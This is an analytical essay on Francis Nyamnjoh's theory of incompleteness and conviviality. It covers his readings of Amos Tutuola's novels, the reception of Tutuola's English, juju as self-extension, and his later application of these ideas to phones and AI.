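# Francis B. Nyamnjoh on Incompleteness and Conviviality, the Groundwork for His Thinking on AI

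## Nyamnjoh, Amos Tutuola and the texts that set out the framework

Francis B. Nyamnjoh is a Cameroonian anthropologist at the University of Cape Town, best known for his philosophy of incompleteness, which holds that every being and every social category depends on others and stays open to change. He considers this condition normal rather than a defect. From it he draws an ethic he calls conviviality: people should recognise that they and everyone else are incomplete and make allowance for it, by repairing relationships and giving up the wish to dominate. He set out both ideas between 2015 and 2017, chiefly in the article *Incompleteness* (2015) and the book *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd* (2017), and later applied them to digital technology and AI. His main source, unusual for a social theorist, is the fiction of Amos Tutuola (1920–1997), a Nigerian storekeeper who retold Yoruba folktales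 in an English that many of his educated countrymen found mortifying.

Nyamnjoh was an established scholar of other subjects before he published on Tutuola. He took his first degrees at the University of Yaoundé and a doctorate at Leicester in 1990, then taught sociology, anthropology and communication studies in Cameroon and Botswana. He ran the publications of CODESRIA, an African social science council based in Dakar, from 2003 to 2009 and moved to Cape Town in August 2009, according to a biography published with the notice of his lecture at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS, 2015). His books from those years deal with belonging and exclusion. *Insiders and Outsiders* (2006) treats citizenship and xenophobia in southern Africa, and other titles cover the African press and the mobile phone. He had also published several novels, which STIAS calls ethnographic, so he was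 already moving between fiction and anthropology.

### Tutuola and his readers

Tutuola came from Abeokuta, in the Yoruba south-west of Nigeria, and had about six years of schooling, often interrupted. *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd* (Nyamnjoh, 2017), a lecture that shares the book's title, outlines his life. From the age of seven he worked as a servant for a man who later sent him to a Salvation Army school. When his father died in 1939 he left school and trained as a blacksmith, and he worked as one for the Royal Air Force in Nigeria from 1942 to 1945. He also sold bread and tried photography. In 1948 he became a messenger at the Department of Labour, and from 1956 until he retired he was a storekeeper at the Nigerian Broadcasting Corporation in Ibadan, writing all the while.

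Many of his stories came from other people. His son Yinka recalled that Tutuola spent his annual leave in his village with a reel-to-reel tape recorder, bought palm wine for his guests and recorded them late into the night as they competed to tell the best tale. He played some of the recordings to people in the city for fun, and he transcribed some and used them in his books.

The London publisher Faber and Faber released Tutuola's first published novel, *The Palm-Wine Drinkard*, in 1952. Its hero, who is devoted to palm wine, goes looking for his dead tapster in the town where the dead live. The Welsh poet Dylan Thomas, reviewing it in the *Observer*, called it a "brief, thronged, grisly, and bewitching story", and other British and American reviewers also praised it. Their praise was also condescending. The literary scholar Bernth Lindfors, whose collection of early reviews Nyamnjoh relies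 on heavily, wrote in summary that they saw Tutuola as a "primitive genius" with a charming naivety.

Educated Nigerians were angry. Lindfors wrote that native speakers found the splintered style an amusing novelty, while Nigerians who had spent years polishing their English found it "a schoolboy's abomination". The encyclopedia entry *Tutuola, Amos 1920–1997* describes the same split in milder terms, reporting that some Nigerian critics feared his English reflected poorly on Nigerians and their literary prospects. Ulli Beier, a German refugee who taught at Ibadan and wrote under the name Akanji, blamed the publisher, Faber, for leaving "guord" for "gourd" and "worm affection" for "warm affection" uncorrected. He thought these errors invited readers to laugh at the author and did nothing for his poetry. V. S. Naipaul, reviewing Tutuola's fourth novel in 1958, asked in what other age bad grammar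 could have been a literary asset.

Foreign reviewers then tired of the later books, while Nigerian critics began to reconsider the early ones. In 1963 the playwright Wole Soyinka praised *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* as an early example of a Nigerian writer combining Yoruba and English experience in an "extravagant, confident whole". By 1975 Lindfors could describe Tutuola's acceptance as universal but qualified, and in 2014 Soyinka, introducing a new edition, saw a "quiet but steady revival". Nyamnjoh adds that students and scholars who hear his talks on Tutuola go looking for the novels, though this is anecdotal evidence from his own audiences.

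### What Nyamnjoh makes of the quarrel

Nyamnjoh treats this reception as evidence about colonial schooling. *Amos Tutuola as a quest hero for endogenous Africa* (Nyamnjoh, 2020) gives his fullest explanation, which is roughly that colonial schools held up Britain as the model of a finished civilisation and correct English as the proof that a pupil had reached it. Ambitious Nigerians accepted this standard and worked to meet it. Then a prestigious London publisher and the London critics applauded a man who had done very little of that work, and who wrote about the world of spirits that the schools had taught their pupils to leave behind. On this account, the anger came from people who had accepted one standard of a finished person and of valid knowledge, and who now saw the British themselves ignore it and wondered what their own effort had been for.

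He calls this standard completeness and attacks it. The *illusion of completeness* is the belief that a person, a culture or a body of knowledge is self-sufficient, finished or superior. He argues that colonial education spread this illusion by teaching English as though it owed nothing to other languages, when every language has grown by borrowing. In Tutuola's novel, a skull borrows body parts to become a "complete gentleman", and Nyamnjoh often points out that the skull at least knew it had debts to pay.

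Nyamnjoh cites the Ugandan poet Okot p'Bitek, whose teachers in the 1950s punished pupils for speaking Acholi in the school compound, and the novelist Adaobi Tricia Nwaubani, who told the BBC in 2016 that her family had banned Igbo at home when she was growing up. He connects both examples with the student protests in South Africa, including Rhodes Must Fall, which began at his university and demanded a less Eurocentric curriculum. The standard also applies to scholarship. In a review of the book, also titled *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd*, Fokwang compares imported academic theories to ready-made clothes, which arrive finished and attractively packaged.

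The account of colonial schooling seems right as far as it goes, but the Tutuola affair supports it less than Nyamnjoh sometimes suggests. Beier had also attributed the anger to young West Africans' suspicion that Europeans were laughing at Tutuola. Nyamnjoh himself says that this complaint deserves a hearing, and recalls Sara Baartman, the southern African woman whom Europeans exhibited as the "Hottentot Venus". A Nigerian could fear a repeat of that without having accepted a colonial idea of perfection. Yet in the 2020 address Nyamnjoh describes the critics as keen to "bleach themselves culturally" and barely acknowledges the more sympathetic motive. Both motives were probably at work, often in the same person, and old reviews can't show how much each mattered. Soyinka also complicates the account, since he had a degree from Leeds and admired the book anyway.

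Nyamnjoh did not need Tutuola to reach his view of the schools. In *A Relevant Education for African Development* (2004), he was already arguing that values acquired in the colonial era "teach the superiority of the West" and make the knowledge that Africa needs seem irrelevant. Tutuola's novels gave him a positive alternative and words for it. In *Introduction*, an essay on the anthropologist James Ferguson, Nyamnjoh calls his own emphasis on incompleteness "Amos Tutuola-inspired".

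Nyamnjoh uses *dualism* to mean a general habit of sorting the world into sharply separated opposites (tradition and modernity, nature and culture, Africa and Europe, male and female), usually ranking one above the other, and then requiring people to pick a side. Philosophers mostly use the word for the split between mind and body. Some critics, for example, were surprised to find aeroplanes and bombs in Tutuola's stories, as if a teller of Yoruba tales would have nothing to do with such things, though he had worked for the Royal Air Force. His religion did not fit these opposites either. He took the Christian name Amos but kept his father's name, Tutuola, and he refused to disown the Yoruba gods whose ceremonies he had watched in his town as a boy.

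On gender, Nyamnjoh draws on the Nigerian anthropologist Ifi Amadiume, who argued that women in precolonial Africa could take up positions usually reserved for men, and that their societies sometimes classed them as men when they did. If Amadiume is right, an observer who assumes that sex and social role always match will misdescribe such a society before starting fieldwork. This is Nyamnjoh's practical complaint against dualism in the social sciences.

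The other term is *endogenous*, which he prefers to "indigenous". People commonly use "indigenous" for a language or custom that is local and old, and that contact with outsiders can only dilute. Nyamnjoh wants a word for local life that changes through negotiation and borrowing but remains the work of the people who live it. African languages were influencing one another long before Europeans arrived, and Africans have since Africanised the European ones. So Tutuola's English counts as endogenous even though English came from abroad. Whether something is endogenous seems to depend much less on where it first came from than on who adapts it and who sets the standard.

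Nyamnjoh says that Tutuola deliberately "yorubanised" English. The critic Abiola Irele, whom he quotes, thought that Tutuola recreated the structures of Yoruba in English spontaneously and was in that sense an "unconscious artist". Tutuola's own remarks fall somewhere between the two views. He told an interviewer that he didn't want his culture to fade away and that, so long as it survived, "I don't mind about English grammar". He clearly meant to preserve his culture, but perhaps didn't plan his sentences much. The idea of the endogenous doesn't depend on such planning, though, because speakers remake languages all the time without intending to.

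Nyamnjoh calls Tutuola's novels ethnographic accounts of popular ideas of reality, and says that stories like them are commonplace across Africa, even if scholars classify them as superstition. The evenings with the tape recorder support his reading, since they tie the books to tales that people really told. But Tutuola selected and reworked what he heard. An early reviewer, Arthur Calder-Marshall, learned that the first novel had begun with a story an old man told over a good deal of palm wine, and found it impossible to say how much came from the old man, the wine or Tutuola. The novels are decent evidence of what one gifted Yoruba storyteller and his circle found worth telling. Claims about Africa as a whole need other evidence, and Nyamnjoh gives a chapter of his book to comparisons with the Grassfields of Cameroon.

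Sanya Osha, who commented on drafts of the book and supplied a commendation for its opening pages, objected to its approach on literary grounds. In *A literary Sarah Baartman*, Osha (2017) wanted a study that would "de-anthropologise" Tutuola and let readers feel his "jagged poetry" afresh. This is partly a complaint that Nyamnjoh should have written a different book. But it has some force against Nyamnjoh in particular, because he wants educated readers to stop condescending to Tutuola, and scholars who consult a writer mainly as a witness to his culture still don't quite give him his due as an artist.

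### The order of the texts

On 14 April 2015 Nyamnjoh gave a lecture at Stellenbosch titled "Incompleteness: Frontier Africa and the Currency of Conviviality". The *Journal of Asian and African Studies* published the article of that name online nine days later and in print in 2017, in volume 52, so some citations date it 2015 and others 2017. In the abstract he argues that incompleteness is "the normal order of things" and that conviviality tempers the delusions of grandeur that go with claims to be complete. He writes that people should seek out what others can add to them, "never as a ploy to becoming complete", but to act and relate to others more effectively. STIAS printed the same abstract with an added sentence offering conviviality as a mode of influence other than coercive violence and control. He mentions neither Tutuola nor colonial schooling in the abstract, and his arguments about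 both come from the 2017 lecture and the 2020 address.

A companion essay, *Amos Tutuola and the Elusiveness of Completeness* (2015), appeared the same year in *Stichproben*, the Vienna journal of African studies. Langaa, in Bamenda, Cameroon, published the book on 15 March 2017. The book grew out of both essays, but work on the three overlapped, so the essays are best read as early reports from a longer project. Nyamnjoh (2017) says in the acknowledgements that the essays "highlight some of the ideas developed in this book", and that he wrote sections of it during fellowships in Stellenbosch, Kyoto and Bellagio in 2015 and 2016.

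Thirteen days after the book came out, Nyamnjoh summarised it in Pretoria in the Archie Mafeje lecture of the University of South Africa. Mafeje, a South African anthropologist who had died ten years earlier to the day, had attacked his own discipline as a handmaiden of colonialism, so the occasion suited the argument. Nyamnjoh reduced the book to five claims:

1. Popular African ideas of reality treat incompleteness as normal, both for persons and for categories such as race, class and gender.
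2. Many Africans are "frontier Africans", who live across divides such as village and city or tradition and modernity, and connect the two sides.
3. Frontier Africans are uneasy with the idea of a wholly autonomous actor, and with the idea that a single, unified self is the only thing that ever acts.
4. Conviviality is the fitting response to incompleteness, and scholars could learn it from popular African ideas about social life.
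5. African universities need a "convivial scholarship", which brings different traditions of knowledge into conversation and claims no final answers.

Nyamnjoh's case for conviviality depends on a strong form of his opening claim, that no person or culture can become complete. If they could, they would have some reason to try, and Nyamnjoh would have to show why they shouldn't.

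## The claim that every being is permanently incomplete

Nyamnjoh calls nearly everything incomplete, including humans, gods, spirits, things and words. In the Mafeje lecture he adds race, place, class, gender, age and religion, none of which is complete without relationships to other humans and to non-human beings. He treats continents the same way. Africa and the rest of the world are incomplete without each other, and both are incomplete without nature and the supernatural. He also holds that the condition is permanent, so no amount of borrowing, learning or cooperation will end it.

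In the 2015 article he qualifies this claim by saying that beings are incomplete because of their possibilities, not because of absences. Someone who could still learn another language is incomplete in this sense, but isn't missing something in the way that a person who has lost a tooth is. In the lecture he makes the same point about gender, saying that being an "in-between" man or woman is no inadequacy, since every masculinity and femininity is unfinished in this sense.

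### Lack, dependence and openness to change

Even with that qualification, "incomplete" can mean at least three things. A being may *lack* something, like a jigsaw with a missing piece, and could in principle be completed by supplying it. It may *depend on others* to exist or act as it does. Or it may be *open to change*, still able to become something else.

Nyamnjoh rejects the idea that incompleteness means lack, and asserts both dependence and openness. He rarely separates these two, though neither implies the other. Each stone in an arch depends on its neighbours, yet a mason can finish the arch. A radium atom is open to change, but it decays without outside help. In *Reimagining African scholarship*, Nyamnjoh (2024) reminds his audience that everyone starts life attached to an umbilical cord. This is excellent evidence of dependence, but he would need a further argument to show that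 nobody is ever finished.

Nyamnjoh also keeps speaking as if incompleteness were a lack. In the same keynote he says that a community of scholars "allows us to overcome our incompleteness". But a permanent condition can't be overcome, and it would only need to be if it were a defect. This is probably just loose wording, and he seems to mean that people can do more together than alone. Still, "incompleteness" ordinarily implies that something is missing, and he has to keep working against that meaning.

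Some of his images fit the claim better than others. In a discussion printed with the keynote, a listener reminded him of an earlier paper on the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. He replied that only by combining their experiences can the men "grasp the whole picture". That implies a whole picture exists and that enough blind men could complete it. He also used the novelist Chinua Achebe's comparison of the world to a dancing masquerade, which fits better because the masquerade keeps moving while people study it, so no number of observers could ever complete the study.

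Openness to change has a long history in philosophy. Inusah (2023), in *A philosophical appraisal of Nyamnjoh's social theory and Whitehead's process ontology*, pairs Nyamnjoh with Alfred North Whitehead, the English philosopher who held that the world consists of processes rather than lasting things. *The parallels between process metaphysics and African metaphysics* finds that four African philosophers (Innocent Asouzu, Mogobe Ramose, Sophie Oluwole and Ada Agada) similarly emphasize reality as becoming, although none of them was familiar with Whitehead.

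Whitehead's own system is a useful check on Nyamnjoh's claim because it combines universal change with a kind of completion. Its basic events grow out of earlier events, reach a fully definite state that Whitehead calls "satisfaction", and then perish. Nyamnjoh could answer that persons and cultures are long histories, not single events. That seems to me a reasonable defence of the claim about people, but it makes the claim narrower than "every being".

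The claim that every being is permanently incomplete is easiest to defend if completeness means needing nobody and being unable to change. No living thing, language or nation fits that description, but few people have ever claimed to fit it. A colonial schoolmaster could rank English above Yoruba while accepting that English contained French words. Nyamnjoh's idea of the illusion of completeness conflates being self-sufficient, being finished and being superior, and evidence of borrowing counts directly against only the first. It also weakens the case for superiority when that case rests on the West having achieved everything by itself, as it often has.

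### The complete gentleman

Nyamnjoh's favourite illustration comes from Tutuola's *The Palm-Wine Drinkard*. The hero reaches a town whose headman has lost his daughter, who had refused every suitor. She was selling goods at the market when she saw a tall man in costly clothes, so handsome that Tutuola says he would have sold for at least £2,000. She asked where he lived, but he didn't answer. She followed him out of town and kept going even after he told her to go home.

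They turned off the road into a forest of terrible creatures, where the man began to return his rented body parts to their owners. He handed back his left foot and paid the fee, then did the same with the right and began to crawl. The woman now wanted to leave, but he told her it was too late to turn back just because he had become a "half-bodied incomplete gentleman". He returned his belly, ribs and chest, then his arms and neck, and finally the skin and flesh of his head, paying each time, until he was only a skull. She ran, but the skull, which could jump a mile in a second, caught her and held her captive in a hole where its family lived.

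In his original reading, Nyamnjoh stresses that the gentleman pays everything he owes and by the end there is no gentleman. Anyone who cleared every debt would dismantle himself in the same way, because he is made up of what he owes to others. Nyamnjoh concludes that being indebted is a normal part of being human. Fokwang reads the tale similarly, calling the gentleman's completeness "a temporary illusion" and describing people in general as the gentleman's kin.

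But the skull still exists after the gentleman has returned every rented part. It has a family and a will of its own, and it can outrun a healthy woman. It moves far better than the gentleman did when he was halfway through returning the parts. It has lost its looks and, with them, its welcome among humans. So within Tutuola's world, the story is good evidence that social standing is borrowed, but it doesn't show that existence is.

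Nyamnjoh could reply that even what the skull brings to the bargain came from earlier relationships, since he describes the skull in the keynote as the relic of a human life, inactive but still full of human desires. This is plausible for real people, who get many of their desires from those who raised them. It fits the novel less well, because Tutuola places the skull in a family of skulls and gives little attention to any human past.

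The difficulty gets worse when Nyamnjoh says in the Mafeje lecture that consciousness matters more than the body that houses it. He cites Tutuola's "born and die" babies, who die and are born again, and whose consciousness exists before and after each body. This would explain how the skull survives. But if consciousness can leave one body for another, then a person doesn't consist of rented limbs, and returning them can't take the person apart. Nyamnjoh also says that each consciousness stays in constant conversation with those of relatives and ancestors. That is the kind of dependence he needs, but the complete gentleman illustrates it poorly.

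### Debts and who pays them

In his 2024 keynote, Nyamnjoh draws a different lesson from the tale. The skull now hears about a king's daughter with impossible standards, borrows the best body parts to win her, and returns them to their lenders because it has integrity. Nyamnjoh says the danger would lie in refusing to return them. He imagines a skull that becomes a star footballer with a leg borrowed from Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi and then won't give it back.

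This seems to clash with the earlier reading, in which full repayment destroys the borrower. The two are compatible if a person should honour each debt while continually taking on new ones. The novel gives this some support, since the skull evidently rents body parts repeatedly. When the hero goes to the market to investigate, the gentleman is there again with a full set.

The word "integrity" is harder to defend. When an audience member asked how the princess felt when she found out, Nyamnjoh answered that her gullibility is a reminder to look beyond appearances, which barely answers the question. The skull pays everyone it has a contract with, yet it imprisons the princess, so a person can evidently settle every debt and still do serious wrong to someone they owe nothing under a contract.

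The rental contracts are also an awkward model for debts in general. Each part has an owner and a price, so the skull can pay off what it owes, but nobody can do that with a debt to a mother or a first language. Nyamnjoh moves towards a looser idea in the discussion, where he says, "What is borrowed need not be returned, but circulated". This works for ideas, since a scholar who lends one still has it, but not for body parts. If the skull passed Ronaldo's leg on to a third player, Ronaldo would still be without it. Much of what people and countries have taken from one another, such as land and labour, is likewise lost to those it was taken from.

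Nyamnjoh recognises that some people never repay what they owe. He compares Tutuola's world with a belief from Cameroon about Msa, a hidden world of abundance where people can obtain what they desire in exchange for human lives. Whoever deals with Msa takes the wealth, and the lives given up are other people's, whereas the skull in Tutuola's story pays its own rent. Nyamnjoh (2024), in a lecture to South African psychologists, describes the illusion of completeness similarly. He associates it with zero-sum games, relationships in which one side must win everything, and says that in them "debt and indebtedness are outsourced to victims". On this view, people who look self-made have usually passed their debts to somebody else. That is often true of colonial fortunes, and historians can check it without settling whether every being is incomplete.

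### From novels to a claim about all beings

Msa also matters as evidence because it is a belief, not an episode in a novel. Osha's complaint about Nyamnjoh's anthropological approach would be serious if Nyamnjoh had only the novels to go on. Osha, who argues for Tutuola's "complete adoption by literature", credits much of Tutuola's imaginative world to D. O. Fagunwa, an earlier Yoruba-language novelist whom Tutuola tried to emulate. If Osha is right, a spirit in Tutuola's forest may be evidence of what Fagunwa invented, and only indirectly of what people in Abeokuta believed.

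Osha grants that Nyamnjoh criticises most anthropological readings of Tutuola and makes a strong case for literature and anthropology working together. Osha's own proposal, to read Tutuola as an explorer of the Yoruba cosmos, is also closer to Nyamnjoh's approach than the review's tone suggests.

Nyamnjoh defends the way he uses the novels mainly by citing Tutuola's village recordings and the popularity of such tales across Africa. He also likens Tutuola to the First Nations storytellers of northern Canada. The anthropologist Julie Cruikshank describes how they use tales of the past to make sense of forces that might otherwise overwhelm them.

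The skull story is indeed widespread. Elphinstone Dayrell, a British colonial official, printed a version in 1910 from the Calabar region, far to the east of Tutuola's home. In that version, too, a skull borrows the finest body parts it can find and marries a choosy young woman. But Dayrell's title is "The Disobedient Daughter Who Married a Skull", and the moral is that girls should listen to their parents and beware of handsome strangers. Tutuola's version can be read that way too. The tale is popular, as Nyamnjoh says, but that doesn't show that its tellers took it to be about the incompleteness of all beings. That interpretation may well be his own.

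Fokwang unintentionally raises a further problem when he notes that J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien have captivated readers around the world with comparable magic. He takes this as a sign that such ideas are not peculiar to Africa. But Tolkien's novels are not evidence of what English people believe about wizards, and Nyamnjoh likewise needs independent evidence that people live by the ideas in the stories. Msa therefore supports his argument better than another novel would.

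Even if he has this evidence and ideas of incompleteness are common across Africa, it doesn't follow that the ideas are true. In the Mafeje lecture he makes a claim about popular conceptions of reality, while in the 2024 keynote he calls incompleteness "a universal truth". The popularity of the idea can't justify the stronger claim, since by his own account the illusion of completeness is popular too. Fiction can suggest a hypothesis and make it vivid, but the support has to come from elsewhere. There is plenty of support for the claim that humans are incomplete, at least in the sense of being dependent, but very little for the claim that gods are. A Christian or Muslim who believes in a God who needs nothing has no reason to abandon that belief because of a story about a skull.

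The best evidence for Nyamnjoh's view of social categories comes from attempts to draw their boundaries. Geschiere (2026), a Dutch anthropologist and long-standing collaborator of Nyamnjoh's, describes several in his response, *Francis Nyamnjoh*. Athenians of the fifth century BC boasted that they alone among the Greeks had sprung from their own soil, although their family histories told of migration. Dutch statisticians defined an *allochtoon*, a person of foreign origin, as anyone with at least one parent born abroad. They then felt obliged to separate Western from non-Western cases, and counted the Japanese as Western. The French politician Jean-Marie Le Pen tried defining the true French as people with four grandparents born in France, but dropped the idea when it turned out that many of his voters had a Spanish, Italian or Polish grandparent. Geschiere uses these cases to warn against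 the politics of belonging, but they also support Nyamnjoh's view better than anything in Tutuola does.

They also raise a question about "African", which is a category like the others. Geschiere thinks that Nyamnjoh's attachment to an African identity "sits uneasily" with his picture of the person as incomplete, though he attributes this partly to his distrust of the word "identity", which the European New Right has used to exclude people. Nyamnjoh can fairly reply that an incomplete category is still real, and that people can be African without agreeing on where Africanness ends. But he can't then consistently say that incompleteness itself belongs to Africa.

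## Composite action, juju and the step to technology

Nyamnjoh holds that every being is incomplete, and he uses three terms to explain how incomplete beings get things done. *Activation* brings a capacity into use through training, a relationship or a tool. This raises a being's *potency*, its power to act at that moment. With enough potency, the being may achieve *efficacy*, which is success in what it was trying to do.

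Nyamnjoh's plainest example is the smartphone. In the 2024 keynote, he describes one that has every app but no charge, and compares it with Tutuola's skull once the borrowed body parts are gone. To use the phone, its owner needs airtime and data as well as electricity. So activation often has several layers, which depend on suppliers who have little to do with one another, and any of them can fail. Even a phone with all three gives its owner only potency, because the person at the other end still has to answer.

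### Where the power to act comes from

A trained body is one source of potency. People in different societies learn different ways of walking, swimming or digging, which the French sociologist Marcel Mauss called "techniques of the body." Nyamnjoh counts such training as activation. A being may also have a gift that makes up for something it can't do, or get help from another being.

Where these fall short, it can turn to an external device. The device that interests Nyamnjoh most is *juju*, the West African term for spells, charms and magical objects. In *ICTs as Juju* (2020), an essay for Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, he defines juju as "a technology of self-activation and self-extension". He calls the body our "first juju", but adds that even the best-trained body eventually meets a task that requires something more.

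None of these sources belongs wholly to the agent. A swimmer learned the crawl from someone who had learned it from someone else, and a charm usually comes from a specialist. Nyamnjoh concludes that whoever acts is a *composite being*, made up of what it has borrowed, inherited and absorbed through its relationships, and that no agent is the sole author of what it does. He likes a proverb from Chinua Achebe's novel *Arrow of God*, which says that when a little bird dances on the path, its drummer must be in the bush nearby.

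But contributing to an act is different from performing it. The farmer who grew a pianist's breakfast helped make the recital possible, though nobody would credit him with the playing. If every contributor counted as an author, each act would have thousands of authors and the word "author" would stop being useful.

Nyamnjoh's considered position is milder than that. In the Mafeje lecture, he grants agency to "singular, plural and composite beings" and leaves room for individual creativity within limits that society sets. In the keynote, he adds that the skull had to choreograph its borrowed limbs so that they moved as one body. Somebody therefore still coordinates the parts, which is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by an author.

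### The Flash-Eyed Mother and the King of Smelling Ghosts

Tutuola's second published novel, *My Life in the Bush of Ghosts* (1954), follows a boy who runs from slave raiders into a forest of ghosts and can't find his way out. Nyamnjoh uses two of the ghosts the boy meets to show how potency works.

The Flash-Eyed Mother cannot move. Her eyes produce fire, which she sells to other ghosts, and this partly makes up for her immobility. But she would starve without the Short Ghosts, who hunt for her. She is powerful at some tasks and helpless at others, so ranking her simply as strong or weak would be a mistake. Nyamnjoh objects to ranking persons and cultures in general for roughly the same reason.

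The King of Smelling Ghosts has a more precarious power. He captures the boy and uses juju to turn him into various animals, including a horse, which the King rides. When the boy steals the juju, the King loses his power over him. The boy then uses the juju to turn himself into a cow and discovers that he doesn't know how to turn back. Herdsmen take him for one of their own cattle.

The theft shows that power can pass from one being to another, and that a ruler may hold it only as long as he holds a certain object. The cow shows that having a power is different from mastering it. The boy had enough potency to change his shape, and the juju did exactly what he asked, but he lacked the King's knowledge, which didn't come with the object. Nyamnjoh generalises the point in the Global Dialogue essay, where he writes that extensions work only partly and some of the time, and that people discover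 their own incompleteness when they face extensions they have not mastered.

The two cases also differ in what the supplier keeps, which matters for what Nyamnjoh says about borrowing. The Flash-Eyed Mother keeps her eyes when she sells fire, so anyone who depends on her for it has to keep coming back. The King loses the power of his juju when he parts with it, and whoever takes it needs him only for the instructions. "Transferable" therefore covers both a service that leaves the supplier in charge and a transfer that ruins him.

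Neither household is a model of cooperation. The King's horse is a captive child, and the King's journeys are composite acts in Nyamnjoh's sense because he could not travel this way without the boy. Nyamnjoh recognizes that people can be used like this, since he calls slaves technology in human form. A planter with a hundred slaves has extended himself enormously, and he is as composite as anyone could be because everything he achieves depends on other people. Being composite is therefore not a virtue in itself, since domination is one way to achieve it. Nyamnjoh needs a separate standard to distinguish the planter from a person with good friends, and he looks for it in conviviality.

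### Who answers for a composite act?

Composite action also makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the Global Dialogue essay, Nyamnjoh gives the drone as an example of a good juju, because its user doesn't need to be present to affect other people "for good or bad". A drone strike may involve a commander, a pilot, the programmers who wrote the targeting software and the company that sold it. Nyamnjoh can explain well why none of them did it alone, but he doesn't explain how to divide the blame among them.

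Nyamnjoh's idea of indebtedness deals mainly with credit. A successful scholar owes thanks to teachers, reviewers and colleagues, and shouldn't pretend otherwise. Extending this idea to harm, so that everyone who contributed to an act shares liability for it, would often be unjust. The boy whom the King rides contributes to the King's journey, but nobody should blame him for what the King does on arrival. Shared liability would also be convenient for powerful people, since a commander and the programmers could blame each other.

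The image of choreography suggests a better answer, though Nyamnjoh doesn't draw it out. Whoever assembles the parts and decides what they will do together should be held responsible first, and other contributors according to how much they knew and how free they were to refuse. This would excuse the captive and hold the King responsible. It works less well where nobody can tell who is in control. Nyamnjoh describes hackers who install spyware on a phone and secretly operate its camera and microphone, and he likens the makers of such spyware to a spirit medium drumming clients into a frenzy. The phone's owner would believe that she was directing it, whereas the people on the path in Achebe's proverb know that there must be a drummer.

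### Consciousness and its containers

The boy who becomes a cow remembers who he is and wants to go home. The episode fits Nyamnjoh's claim that consciousness matters more than the body, or "container", that houses it. In the Mafeje lecture, Nyamnjoh says that in Tutuola's universe existence "materialises through the consciousness that gives it meaning". A being can move from one container to another, or appear as an animal, a spirit or a human, and remain the same being.

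The claim is plausible about identity, since most readers will agree that the cow is the boy and that the herdsmen have made a mistake. It is much less plausible about action, because the boy can't explain himself to the herdsmen and they treat him according to his shape. Nyamnjoh's own account of activation implies this too. If the body is the first juju, changing someone's body changes their potency. The container may therefore matter little to who someone is but still greatly affect what they can do, including whether anyone listens to them.

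The transformations also give less support than Nyamnjoh suggests to his argument that selves have no firm edges. Discussing ecology in an interview, *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World* (Mohan and Nyamnjoh, 2024), he says that in Tutuola's novels the boundaries between the self and other humans and non-humans dissolve as creatures change form. The boy's body has no fixed boundary, but his self stays largely intact, which is why he suffers as a cow. A story in which he gradually became content to eat grass would have supported Nyamnjoh's argument better.

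The idea of loose containers explains why Nyamnjoh could so easily fit digital technology into his framework. If consciousness isn't tied to one body, a person can be in several places at once, or act in a place where their body isn't. He calls this "presence in simultaneous multiplicity". A grandmother's phone call is an ordinary example, though the same ability sounds like magic when a sorcerer has it.

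### From charms to smartphones

In 2017 Nyamnjoh was still proposing the comparison, telling an audience in Pretoria that there was "an interesting conversation to be had" between the spells Tutuola's characters use to master time and space and the kinds of presence made possible by television, the internet and mobile phones. In his book of the same year, he also compared Tutuola's spirits with humanoid robots. By his own principle about containers, we can't tell from a robot's human shape whether anyone is inside, but Tutuola's spirits plainly have minds and appetites. So the comparison is easier to accept for bodies that someone has assembled or altered than for the beings who live in them.

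By 2020 he was explicitly calling a well-equipped smartphone "one of the most sensational juju in vogue". He says that charms are not much different from computers, books, electricity, washing machines, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, since all of them let people do what they couldn't do unaided. He points out that many practitioners of juju see no conflict between the two kinds of device. Marabouts, the Muslim diviners and healers of West Africa, advertise online to clients in France, Canada and Belgium. In Cameroon, diviners use computers and phones to summon relatives living abroad to answer for the troubles of the family at home.

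He wants African scholars to draw theory from such beliefs. The MyJoyOnline news report *ICT is modern juju* quotes him telling a conference of communication researchers that Africans could contribute to "the theorisation of digitisation" if they stopped regarding juju as satanic and primitive. He objected that they were learning about information technology from other cultures when they had relevant ideas of their own.

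A phone differs from a charm in that engineers can show how it works, and it works even for people who don't believe in it. Nyamnjoh emphasises instead that phones, like charms, often fail when people need them most. That is true, but a device that sometimes fails is very different from one that has never been shown to work. Nyamnjoh can't easily dismiss this difference, because in his lecture on medicine, *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (2024), he approves of poor patients who refuse to rank healing traditions in advance and prefer "to judge by results". By that standard, phones do well at carrying voices over long distances.

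The comparison holds up better as a description of what the devices do in people's lives, which can be accurate even if charms don't work. Both juju and phones extend a person's reach, depend on specialists the user has to trust, and let some people influence others from a distance. Nyamnjoh also insists that juju has hierarchies, so people with stronger devices can see and control more than people with weaker ones.

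The idea of technology as self-extension isn't new either. In 1964 the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described media as extensions of the human body and senses. Nyamnjoh mainly adds an interest in the others involved: the specialist who prepared the charm, the lender who wants it back and the drummer in the bush. He is less convincing when he writes that borrowing and technology point people towards humility, because in the same essay he complains that phones encourage narcissism and self-indulgence. Dependence on a device may be a good reason for humility, but many phone users don't draw that conclusion.

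### "ICTs as Juju" in Frankfurt, and what he has said about AI

Nyamnjoh returned to the subject on 19 June 2023 at Goethe University in Frankfurt, in the third of his four Jensen Memorial Lectures for the Frobenius Institute. He gave the lecture the same title as the 2020 essay. Langaa published the series the next year as *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality*, in which "ICTs as Juju" runs to nearly a hundred pages, about as many as the other three lectures combined. According to the book's description, the lectures can inform "growing ambivalence" about digital technologies, particularly AI.

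The better-known phrase "this anxious age of artificial intelligence" is Mamadou Diawara's, not Nyamnjoh's. Diawara, a professor at the university who also wrote the book's preface, used it in an endorsement that the Frobenius Institute printed in its *Publication of the Ad. E. Jensen Lecture 2023*. He writes that Nyamnjoh recommends taking seriously "an ancestral tradition of self-extension through creative imagination" in such an age. The wording about self-extension closely follows Nyamnjoh's 2020 essay.

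*The illusion of limitlessness* (Igboin, 2025) cites page 145 of the book for a warning about an out-of-control race to build "ever more powerful digital minds". The wording is almost identical to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Nyamnjoh was probably quoting the letter, and a quotation doesn't show how far he agreed with it.

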